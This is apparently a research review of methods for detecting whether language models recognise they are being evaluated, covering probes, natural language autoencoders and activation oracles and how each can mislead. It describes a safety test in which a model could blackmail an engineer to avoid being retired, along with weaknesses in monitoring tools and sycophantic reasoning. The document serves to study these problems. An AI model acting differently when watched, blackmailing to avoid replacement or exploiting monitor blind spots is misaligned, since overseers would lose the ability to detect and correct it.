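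Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with up to about 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In the models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons were about formatting or artificial-looking details. Near 12 billion, the share was about 60%, and most of the other reasons involved remembering a benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose. They also had a language model reword the test-like parts of 200 prompts that the models had confidently classed as evaluations. The rewording alone changed the verdict in 48.2% of cases, averaged over the six models.

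Neither experiment measures what a model recognises without being asked, and a model's stated reasons may differ from the computation that produced its verdict. Still, both experiments give reason to doubt that changing the format leaves the model's belief unchanged, particularly in small models. Devbunova's study establishes that the standard probe tracks format, but showing that the probe misreads the model would require separate evidence of what the model believed after each rewrite.

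Another experiment by Nayan and colleagues shows how this assumption can affect the interpretation. They used prompts from a dataset about whether a model is in testing or deployment, and in one version they added an opening sentence saying that the assistant was an AI undergoing testing. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy then rose by 27.5 percentage points on the testing prompts and fell by 57 points on the deployment prompts. A logistic regression probe trained on the original prompts still separated the two groups almost perfectly, with a score of 0.991. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the rewrite damaged the model's answers but not its internal representation.

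Saying "testing" more often may instead have been the correct response, because the model had just been told that it was in a test. The probe kept sorting the prompts by their original labels, as a probe that merely describes the prompt would. The score cannot show which explanation is right, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts. If the added sentence moved every reading towards "evaluation" by the same amount, the score would not change. The tester would need to compare the readings themselves before and after the edit.

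### Earlier evidence from probes for knowledge

Surface cues had already caused problems for probes meant to detect what a model knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labeled answers. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". If the probe gives the probability that a text is true, its two outputs should add up to 1. The paper argues that few features other than truth are likely to have consistency properties like this.

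Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the training objective does not single out truth. For a question *q* with the two versions *x*⁺ and *x*⁻, CCS trains the probe *p* to minimise

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term penalises outputs that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises the uninformative output of 0.5 for both. Let *h*(*q*) be any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If *p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*), the outputs add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms are 0. A banana detector can meet the objective as well as a truth detector can. The proof does not establish which one training will produce, so Farquhar and colleagues tested that with edits.

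In the first experiment, probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then trained new probes on the edited prompts. Probes trained on the original reviews had done well, but the accuracy of the new ones was 50%, which is chance. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed". The CCS results depended on the random starting values, and a substantial number of the 50 CCS probes identified the added word perfectly.

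The second experiment used a more realistic addition to the prompt. The researchers introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The unsupervised probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. In a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

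In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the item. Instead, it included worked examples in which she classified texts correctly, except that she gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the answer Alice would give about companies but stayed fairly accurate on other topics. The simpler methods mostly kept giving the right answer.

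Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the second experiment could have matched Alice's opinion without finding the beliefs of a simulated person. Each text used "positive" or "negative" once for Alice's opinion and once for the proposed answer, so a probe could match her opinion by checking whether the two words were the same. The edit shows that the added sentence controls the answer, but only further edits can show which part of the sentence matters.

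#### Later results

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic distractions. Some methods used no labels, and others learned from easy labelled examples in the hope of generalising to hard ones. The main task was to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two options. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that a character's opinion stands out more to the model than punctuation or tense.

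They found the same pattern without adding anything to the text, using political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, nearly all the methods matched the political labels more closely than the accuracy labels. Combining many probes, or combining labelled and unlabelled training, sometimes helped but did not reliably solve the problem. Grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately did not reliably solve it either.

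*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes the opposite difficulty, where the feature the tester wants does not stand out at all. The researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. Their method, which looks for labels that are consistent with one another according to the model, did no better than random guessing.

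### Do matched-pair probes avoid the format problem?

If benchmark questions and chat messages differ in too many ways, researchers can instead train a probe on pairs of prompts that differ only in what they say about evaluation. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) do this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They use 16 pairs, with wording such as "You are talking to a real user" in one prompt and "You are talking to an AI evaluator" in the other. The prompts in each pair match in topic, style and length. The average difference in activations between them gives the probe's direction.

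Heidari and colleagues tested the direction by comparing 100 user messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, with 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In every model, the direction scored above 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions scored about 0.5, so the two sets do not separate along just any direction.

The training pairs hold format fixed, but the test prompts come from MASK and WildChat, which differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect these differences because the training pairs contain none of them. This is reasonable, but a direction built from such pairs could still respond to these differences in new prompts.

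Let *d* be the probe's direction, and suppose the average activations of the two test sets differ by *e* + *r*, where *e* comes from the model's recognition of a test and *r* from topic, style and length. The average probe scores then differ by *d*·*e* + *d*·*r*. Matched pairs help keep *r* out of the calculation of *d*, but *d*·*r* is zero only if *d* is at right angles to *r*. For instance, a model that associates the words "AI evaluator" with exam-style text could have a direction for evaluation that overlaps with its direction for exam formats. The comparison with random directions cannot rule out this overlap, because a random direction has no particular connection with evaluation or exam formats.

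One result suggests that the concern applies in practice. For the largest model, Nemotron, Heidari and colleagues also averaged the readings over all the words of the prompt. They set a threshold using GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and applied it to MASK. In the middle and late layers, accuracy fell below chance because MASK prompts lay on the opposite side of the user messages from the other benchmarks. If the direction tracked only evaluation, it should not reverse between benchmarks.

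Steering gives some evidence that the direction is related to evaluation. When Heidari and colleagues pushed Qwen3-8B's activations towards the evaluation side, its average score for expressing awareness of a test rose by up to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. Without steering, however, the direction was a poor predictor of which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. In four of the six models, the rank correlation was no stronger than a random direction could produce.

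Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes on their sign-printing model, including a direction from the same 16 pairs. Of their directions, it steered the model most effectively, but it did not reliably predict the sign. Evidently, adding a direction to change a model's behaviour is easier than using that direction to read what the model has recognised.

Matched pairs therefore avoid the format problem in training, but the validation does not rule it out. A direct check would run the finished probe on user messages before and after changing their format, but Heidari and colleagues do not report one. The closest available evidence is the weak performance of similar probes in the Gemma models.

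### What does a failure establish?

An answer depends on a surface cue if editing only that cue changes the answer more often than a comparable paraphrase would. Devbunova's standard probe depends on benchmark layout in this sense, whatever the model believes, because the rewrites raised its share of "evaluation" outputs from 0% to 94.5%. Calling this an error also assumes that the model's belief stayed the same.

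A failure is much weaker evidence about what the target model represents. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with "Banana" and with Alice, the activations still contained information about the reviews that the unsupervised probes missed. When the researchers plotted the activations, the reviews separated into positive and negative groups, though less prominently than they separated by the added text. Logistic regression trained on the right answers also worked well in all their experiments.

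The choice of probe can change the result even when the training labels are the same. On the prompts that Nayan and colleagues rewrote, logistic regression scored at least 0.98, while a probe that used only the difference between the two groups' average activations stayed near chance. Someone who tried only the second probe might have concluded that the model did not represent the distinction. Devbunova reports that the standard probe failed but says explicitly that the results do not show that evaluation awareness is absent.

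A second probe that succeeds where the first failed may still not reveal the variable the tester wanted. With film reviews, a person can read the text to confirm that the new probe has found the right property. But the repaired evaluation probe shows only that Llama's activations distinguish Devbunova's evaluation prompts from the user messages in both formats, which they could do even if the model did not represent the prompts as tests.

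## Can the test support a reading of a belief that nobody can observe?

In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers looked for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 without any record of what the model believed. One of their safety tests checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle. In a simulated company, the model learns that Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one run, the model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But when the researchers applied a natural language autoencoder to the model's activations, the autoencoder's output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

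Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not compare that text with the model's belief, so they changed conditions that should raise or lower the belief and checked whether the readings moved in the same direction. The quality of this evidence matters because auditors now commonly use these autoencoders before a model's release (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*). During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned.

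### How the researchers measured awareness

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens (words or parts of words) from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls. The verbalizer wrote an explanation of the activation at each token, and an automated grader decided whether the explanation showed awareness of an evaluation. One positive verdict flagged the whole transcript. A separate grader looked for awareness that the model had put into words. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 97% of them.

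That agreement shows that the grader applies the paper's criteria well, but it isn't evidence that the explanations are right about the model. Some of the criteria are also debatable. The grader was supposed to separate direct references to a test from descriptions of a task's format. It counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as aware (GPQA is a benchmark of very hard science questions) and "Indian chemistry exam format" as not aware. It also counted "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" as aware. But a student could paste an MMLU-style question into a chat, so this phrase describes what the text resembles, not whether the model thought it was in a test.

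As a baseline, the researchers applied the same measure to ordinary use. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports a rate below 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned an evaluation. It reached 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding.

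The 5% threshold is very close to the Claude Code baseline of two flags in 50 transcripts. That baseline is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from Claude Code. The SWE-bench figure is well outside that range.

### The realism rewrites

The researchers also had Claude rewrite each user prompt in eleven evaluations to make it more realistic, which should make the model less likely to believe that it is in a test. These are fact-changing edits with a stated direction. The researchers left the system prompts unchanged because they often contain tool descriptions that an evaluation needs to run. They spot-checked that the rewrites preserved the original task, and a separate Claude grader often judged the new version more realistic.

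The published example is a GPQA question about identifying a compound from its NMR spectrum, which chemists use to work out a molecule's structure. The original begins "You have prepared an unknown organic compound", gives the data and ends with four options labelled (A) to (D). The rewrite begins "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab", gives the same data, lists the same four candidates in a sentence without letters, and ends with "Thanks!"

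On all eleven evaluations, the rate of flagged transcripts was the same or lower after the rewrite. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that several of the differences are within noise, partly because some rates were already too low to fall much further. Ties make the pattern weaker evidence. If the rewrites had no effect and a fall was as likely as a rise, the chance of seeing *k* falls and no rises would be 2⁻ᵏ, which is 1 in 2,048 for eleven falls but 1 in 32 for five falls and six ties. The rewrites probably lowered the readings on some evaluations, but the pattern is weak evidence about any particular one.

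### From a lower reading to a lower belief

A lower reading supports a conclusion about belief only if the rewrite lowered the belief and changed nothing else that could have lowered the reading. Separately, the explanations must describe the activations correctly.

The evidence that the belief fell is indirect. A Claude grader's rating of a prompt as realistic shows only how the prompt looks to that grader. Opus 4.6 might still have recognised a hard chemistry problem with four candidate answers as benchmark material, or picked up signs of a test from the unchanged system prompt. In that case an accurate reading should have stayed the same, and the observed fall would count against the autoencoder. Settling this requires separate evidence of what the model recognised. Donnelly and colleagues sought such evidence by training a model to mark its own awareness.

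The GPQA rewrite also changed several things at once. It removed the lettered layout, replaced the examiner's "you" with a chemist's "I", and added a greeting and a backstory. The new text also no longer matched the published question, which the model may have seen in training. An answerer that only detects lettered options would pass this test, and Devbunova's format-sensitive probe very probably would too.

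Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this objection to the whole experiment. They accept that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. But they argue that a state representing benchmark formatting, or the artificial feel of a prompt, would respond to all the manipulations in the same way as a belief. In terms of probability, let *D* be the observed fall, *B* the hypothesis that the readings follow belief and *F* the hypothesis that they follow format. Then

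P(*B* | *D*) / P(*F* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *B*) / P(*D* | *F*)] × [P(*B*) / P(*F*)].

If both hypotheses predict a fall with near certainty, the ratio in the first brackets is about 1, and the result barely changes the odds between them. The result is still evidence against the hypothesis that the readings are unrelated to either.

The objection about formatting is strongest for exam-style benchmarks. Kyle's story and a request to fix a software bug have no lettered options, so for those evaluations the more serious alternative is that the autoencoder responds to contrived details, such as an affair that is revealed just when the model has a motive for blackmail.

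#### Edits that would separate the explanations

A tester could distinguish these possibilities by changing one feature of the GPQA prompt at a time. The two Claude Code transcripts suggest another possibility, that the reading rises whenever a conversation is about testing. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

| Edit | Reading follows belief | Reading follows layout | Reading follows talk of testing |
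|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only the lettered layout from the original | may fall | falls | no change |
| Keep the lettered layout and add convincing signs of a real user | falls | no change | no change |
| Keep the chat version and add signs of a test without mentioning one | rises | no change | no change |
| Keep the chat version and have the user say they are writing an exam | no change | no change | rises |

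Removing only the letters cannot show whether the reading tracks the model's belief or the layout, because the model may itself treat lettered options as a sign of a test. Edits that keep the layout are more useful. For example, the chemist could paste in the original question, letters included, with raw instrument files and a rambling account of a failed synthesis. If the reading fell, the layout could not be the reason. In the chat version, signs of a test could include an unfilled template field or a tool result dated before the experiment.

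The tester would also need a paraphrase that keeps the examiner's voice and the lettered options but changes about as many words as the realism rewrite. If that paraphrase lowered the reading just as much, the original wording probably caused the higher reading, perhaps because the model had memorised it. All three of Anthropic's manipulations were meant to change the belief, so none of them tests whether the reading stays the same when the belief doesn't change.

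These edits could also give an unclear result. If the chemist's instrument files didn't change the reading, the reading might depend on the layout, or the files might not have changed the model's belief.

### Do the other manipulations help?

The comparison between evaluations and ordinary use has the same weakness as the rewrites, but on a larger scale, because the two groups differ in subject, length and much else. As a harder control, the researchers included real traffic that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safety training. Such requests can look like those in a safety test, but awareness readings were low there too. This makes it less likely that harmful subject matter alone produces the higher readings in evaluations.

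Steering addresses the format objection more directly because it leaves the prompt unchanged. The researchers took the activations on a prompt saying that the model was being tested and subtracted those on a matched control prompt. They added the difference to the model's activations at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of a typical activation's size. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness of testing raised the readings and steering away from it lowered them. This held even for MMLU and GPQA, where the model never mentioned a test.

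However, the added vector goes into the same layer that the verbalizer reads. A verbalizer can describe an inserted vector, and Bazzani and Mossing use this ability to test autoencoders by injecting vectors for 58 concepts and checking whether the text mentions them. The verbalizer might therefore report more awareness only because the researchers added a vector for "testing", whatever the model believed.

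An older set of transcripts gives somewhat better evidence. On three alignment evaluations where the unsteered model showed some awareness of being tested, steering away from that awareness lowered both the autoencoder's readings and the rate at which the model itself mentioned a test. The vector evidently affected the model's behaviour as well as the verbalizer's input. But the model could have become less inclined to mention testing without changing what it believed about its situation.

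Detection of lettered layouts therefore cannot explain all the results, but a broader alternative can. The model may represent a text as resembling test material, or as being about tests, without concluding that it is itself being tested. The autoencoder would naturally report this because its training began with summaries written by Claude, and the instructions for those summaries suggested describing signs of genre, style and structure.

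### Direction and calibration

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that their readings and the model's belief move in the same direction. They warn against taking a 20% reading as the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, and they call the rule of flagging a transcript for any one of 50 tokens arbitrary. The readings only have to rise when the belief rises, without matching its actual rate or strength as a calibrated measure would, so a reading could be 10% when the belief is 90%.

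The number of tokens read can greatly change the result. Suppose each explanation has the same independent chance *f* of a positive verdict. The chance of flagging a transcript from *n* explanations, one per token, is then 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *n* = 50, the 26% rate on SWE-bench corresponds to *f* ≈ 0.6%. For the same model and problems, the rate would be about 6% if the researchers read 10 tokens and about 45% if they read 100. Real explanations from one transcript are not independent, but the rate would still depend on how many tokens the researchers read.

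On the blackmail test, the autoencoder's reading was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. This is partly because 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss a short passage. But the researchers also looked at tokens right beside the model's remarks about testing, and the explanations there did not indicate awareness either, so reading more tokens might not fix the problem.

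This also limits comparisons between evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their measure to compare conditions or evaluations, not as an absolute one. The manipulations support comparing an evaluation with its own rewrite much better than ranking different evaluations. Comparing an evaluation with its rewrite requires only that a given belief produce the same reading in both versions. Ranking SWE-bench above the destructive-coding test requires this to hold across two quite different tasks, and the blackmail result suggests that the link between belief and reading varies.

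Calibration needs cases where the right answer is known, which exist for only some hidden facts. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option in each. The square marked the correct answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square from that question and ran it again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced it. They could then count how often a judge who saw only the autoencoder's text was right about whether the square had influenced the answer. A second run can settle this because the hidden fact is what the model would have done without the hint, but no single rerun can settle whether Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test.

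### Does a good reconstruction score support the wording?

Even if the extra edits showed that an activation changes with the model's belief, a reader of the autoencoder's text would still need a reason to trust its description of that activation. A good reconstruction score is not enough, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

Suppose an explanation combines *u*, "a chemistry question in exam style", with *v*, "the model believes it is in a test". The reconstructor turns them into a vector *R*(*u*, *v*), and the error is ‖*h* − *R*(*u*, *v*)‖², where *h* is the original activation. If replacing *v* with a false statement *v*′ gives nearly the same vector, the error is also nearly the same, so training does not favor the true statement. A false statement could even improve the score if its words moved the vector closer to *h*.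 Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards a text for picking out the right activation but does not check its claim about what the activation does.

#### How much the score depends on single claims

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this on a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. The explanations averaged 0.84 on a similarity score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then had a language model alter only one specific claim at a time, and counted the claim as grounded if the score fell by more than 0.05. Only 2.1% of 1,517 claims met that standard.

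The true share is probably higher, because in a control, a similar method found a topic known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time. Other edits gave clearer results. Paraphrasing the explanation preserved 89% of the score, while masking its content words preserved only 4%. The score evidently depends on the general subject and hardly at all on individual details.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar gap. Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor to judge which of two texts better fits an activation. It ranked the true explanation above explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. In a sample of 35, it ranked the true explanation above fluent rivals with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with guessing given the standard error of 6.7 points. The false claims were about the conversation,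 so anyone can check them. Neither Denamganaï nor Dingeto tested claims about what a model believes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a little more signal in the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, where deleting true claims about the input increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones did. The difference was noisy, and they call the reconstructor a weak check on single claims. They also found that broad themes were more often accurate than details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at several neighbouring tokens. "This is an evaluation" is closer to a theme than to a detail, which is some reason to trust it. But the awareness measure needs only one explanation to flag a transcript, so it doesn't use recurrence. Requiring two or three nearby explanations to agree would be a stricter test.

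#### What further training does to the text

In the Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training for better reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing found that reconstruction kept improving after the first 100 rounds of training, but the explanations became less useful for identifying how the model had solved a maths problem or when a passage was written.

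In experiments that planted material in the starting summaries, reconstruction training removed text that didn't help reconstruct the activations but kept false text that did. With Qwen2.5-7B, researchers ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Training removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 rounds, since a fixed sentence carries no information about a particular activation. When the researchers started from deliberately false summaries instead, the finished autoencoder accounted for 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for one trained normally. A judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as accurate, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

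In small models trained on invented stories, Dingeto found that a false word can become a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation placed her at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94, and changing either false word lowered the score. The score mostly stopped depending on such words when the reconstructor was trained independently. The Claude autoencoders show little sign of such codes, since paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French reduced the score only slightly.

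Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which a language model judge rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, and the share of accurate claims about the text rose substantially. However, the judge could score only claims it could verify, and it could not verify a claim that the model believes it is being tested.

#### Testing a claim by editing the explanation

Šekrst and Geld propose checking such a statement against the model's behaviour, using a technique from the original autoencoder research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt indicating that even numbers would be rewarded and asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the autoencoder's explanation, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. The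 model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead.

This shows that the edited words correspond to something that affects the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that it could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. A tester could check for evaluation awareness in the same way, by changing "a safety evaluation" to "a real request". The result would be informative only if the tester already knew of some behaviour, other than talking about tests, that changes when the model believes it is being tested.

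## What if the answerer only reconstructs the input and reasons from it?

An answerer that uses activations only to recover the input text, and then reasons from that text, performs text inversion. It resembles ARC's human simulator, but with a language model's judgment in place of a person's. Edits that expose a format detector don't expose a text-inverting answerer, because it can use the whole text and reason about it sensibly.

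Let *f*(*x*) be the hidden fact the target model computes from input *x*, and let *g*(*x*) be the answerer's guess from the recovered text. An edit from *x* to *x*′ can change both. If *f* and *g* agree on both inputs, the answerer passes either kind of pair without reading anything the target model added to the text.

Writing more pairs of the same sort doesn't solve this. Suppose *f* and *g* differ on a fraction *d* of the test inputs, and each input belongs to one pair. Then at most a fraction 2*d* of the pairs contain a disagreement, and the answerer can fail only those pairs. If its guesses match the target model on 99% of inputs, it fails at most 2% of pairs. The tester therefore has to look for inputs on which *f* and *g* differ.

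In an invented example, the target model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, while the answerer has correctly learned that it is Canberra. Each input mentions one city, and the question is whether the target model treats that city as a national capital.

| City in the input | Target model's belief, *f* | Text-inverting answerer, *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | yes |
| Lyon | no | no |
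| Canberra | no | yes |
| Sydney | yes | no |

Changing Paris to Lyon turns both columns from yes to no, so the answerer passes. It fails when Canberra is changed to Sydney, because its answer goes from yes to no when it should go from no to yes. It also fails when Paris is changed to Sydney, because its answer changes when it should stay the same. But a tester who doesn't know about the target model's false belief would expect yes for Canberra and no for Sydney, and would therefore pass the text-inverting answerer and fail one that reported the belief correctly.

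Any method that reads activations could in principle reconstruct the input text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different input texts lead to different activations in transformer language models. They found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from activations. An activation oracle doesn't run that algorithm, but about 600,000 of its million training examples have it predict nearby words, which trains a less exact version of the same skill.

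Activations depend only on the text and the target model's weights. Once an answerer has reconstructed the text, the activations can only tell it more about the model. A test for text inversion therefore needs a fact about the model that the answerer could not work out from the text and its own knowledge.

### Text-only baselines

The simplest check is to ask the same questions of a model that is given the input text but not the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to a task that earlier studies had used as evidence that answerers read activations. The target model processes a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the answerer has to name the country's currency. The other questions cover the origins of foods, athletes' sports and positions, the makers of products, and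 the constellations of stars.

They tested two methods on Llama 3.1 and Ministral, each with 8 billion parameters. Latent Interpretation Tuning trains a copy of the target model to answer questions from its activations, much like an activation oracle. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a copy that gets no such training. On Llama, the trained answerer averaged 0.64, the same as the text-only baseline, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, the trained answerer averaged 0.61, Patchscopes 0.27 and the baseline 0.68.

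The trained answerer beat the baseline on some categories, such as athletes' sports on Llama (0.84 against 0.76), but lost on others. Because the two tie on average, a high score on this task is no evidence that the answerer read the target model's knowledge. The tie doesn't establish that the answerer reconstructed the input and guessed from it either, since both methods would give the same score. Li and colleagues conclude that such tasks can show whether information about the input survives in the activations, but not whether the target model adds anything.

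They then carried out text inversion explicitly by training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from Llama's activations at layer 15. They gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. With activations from every position, this two-step answerer averaged about 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the trained answerer reading the same layer. The activations therefore contain enough of the text to explain the trained answerer's scores, though it may have reached those scores in some other way. Reconstruction from a single activation was much less accurate and matched Patchscopes on only about half of the categories.

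#### How strong should the reader be?

A text-only baseline is easy to beat if the model reading the text makes poor use of it. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried for each question, Qwen was more accurate when it read a natural language autoencoder's explanations of a few activations than when it read the document.

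That doesn't rule out text inversion. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone, so the text contained the clues. Bazzani and Mossing reasonably take their result as a sign that Qwen recognises these attributes without being able to report them. But an answerer that beats a weak reader may still have found only what a strong reader could get from the text.

They contrast such questions with their black-square test, which concerns the target model's behaviour. Scores on that test stopped improving after early training. One possible explanation they consider is that activations contain little information of this kind. They cite a comparison in which several activation-reading tools predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than a reader of the transcript.

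The closest possible baseline is a copy of the target model that is trained the same way as the oracle but receives the preceding text instead of activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that this baseline performed about as well as the oracle in a run early in the project, but cautions that a single early run is not strong evidence. A tie would also be hard to interpret, because a copy of the target model that reads the same text can compute much the same activations itself. The paper also notes that an oracle that never beat this baseline could still help to audit a different model or to locate information in a particular activation, but would add nothing as a monitor.

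An oracle may also answer from facts stored in its own weights, without using the activations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, saw this when they asked oracles about topics that Qwen models censor, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. The oracles are fine-tuned copies of Qwen, and their weights already contain the censored facts. Their answers without activations were comparable to or better than their answers with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version, recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations and tasks that control for text inversion.

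### The same words in a different context

A tester can also compare activations from the same few words in two contexts. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one with a key fact missing. In one pair, the complete problem gives the length and width of a swimming pool, while the incomplete one gives only its floor area. They took 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from Qwen3-32B's reasoning and collected activations from each fragment in both contexts.

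In 53 of the 54 comparisons, the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing. It reported missing information in 59% of cases with the complete problem and 57% with the incomplete one, and it named the missing fact at most once. This is poor performance if the target model's confusion is present in the activations at those words. The model's reasoning on the incomplete problems showed confusion, but the activations at a short neutral phrase may not encode it. If a probe could distinguish the two sets of activations, that would show that the oracle had missed something.

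Two other tasks also went badly:

- **Arithmetic.** The target model had to answer without written reasoning, and the oracle had to predict its answer. The oracle kept giving "10" or "12", even when the right answer was 138 or −8369. An oracle that recovered the problem and worked it out would have passed, so this failure points to weak reading in general more than to text inversion.
- **Sycophancy.** A hint about the user's preference made the model switch its answer from A to B, and its reasoning then defended B without mentioning the user. With activations from the whole reply, the oracle separated 10 such replies from 10 ordinary ones with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe scored 0.77, but Jakkli and colleagues measured that on the probe's own training data.

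The oracle was better at explaining why a model was about to reconsider a step in its reasoning. It gave a correct and specific reason for about 10% of 2,300 such moments. About 5% remained after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. To find out what the oracle was using, they edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would reconsider for a different reason, but kept the words at the reading point the same.

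The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but in all 8 it repeated a keyword from just before the reading point. In one of these, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked only the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to doubts about the other digits, but the text just before the reading point already mentioned the "units digit".

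The activations at a word depend on everything before it, so they can differ between two inputs even when the words at the reading point are identical. An oracle that can recover only the nearby words will fail the comparison, but one that recovers the earlier context can pass by reasoning from it, so the test can miss more capable forms of text inversion.

#### How AObench tries to get round the text

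AObench, a set of tests released with *Building Better Activation Oracles*, includes this comparison under the name "Not Just Reading Tokens". Other tasks cover things the text has not yet stated. In one, the oracle must predict which option the target model would choose on an MMLU question if it had to stop reasoning and answer immediately. In another, the oracle must predict whether the model is about to revise its line of thought.

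The researchers used a similar idea to write training questions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a target model's written reasoning and had it split the reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausible to answer from the activations there. Replacing the older question set with this one raised the oracle's chance-adjusted AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, and the full set of training changes raised it to 0.435.

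The second requirement matters as much as the first. If the target model's state doesn't yet determine what it will do, even a perfect reader of that state could not answer, and training on such questions would reward guessing. Whether a question meets the first requirement again depends on the reader, since the opening of an argument is often enough to predict how it will continue. The researchers advise testing a text-only model on the questions to see whether it fails.

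The number of activations supplied also affects the comparison. When the original oracle explained why Qwen3-8B was about to reconsider, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The oracle matched Qwen reading the full text when given about 20 activations and beat it when given 50, so an evaluation that supplied only one activation would not have shown this advantage.

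#### A fixed threshold can hide a signal

On one AObench task, the oracle must classify a chain of reasoning as sycophantic or not. The original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, because oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "no" to everything. When the researchers compared its scores for "yes" and "no" instead, the AUC was 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen sycophantic case had an 83% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

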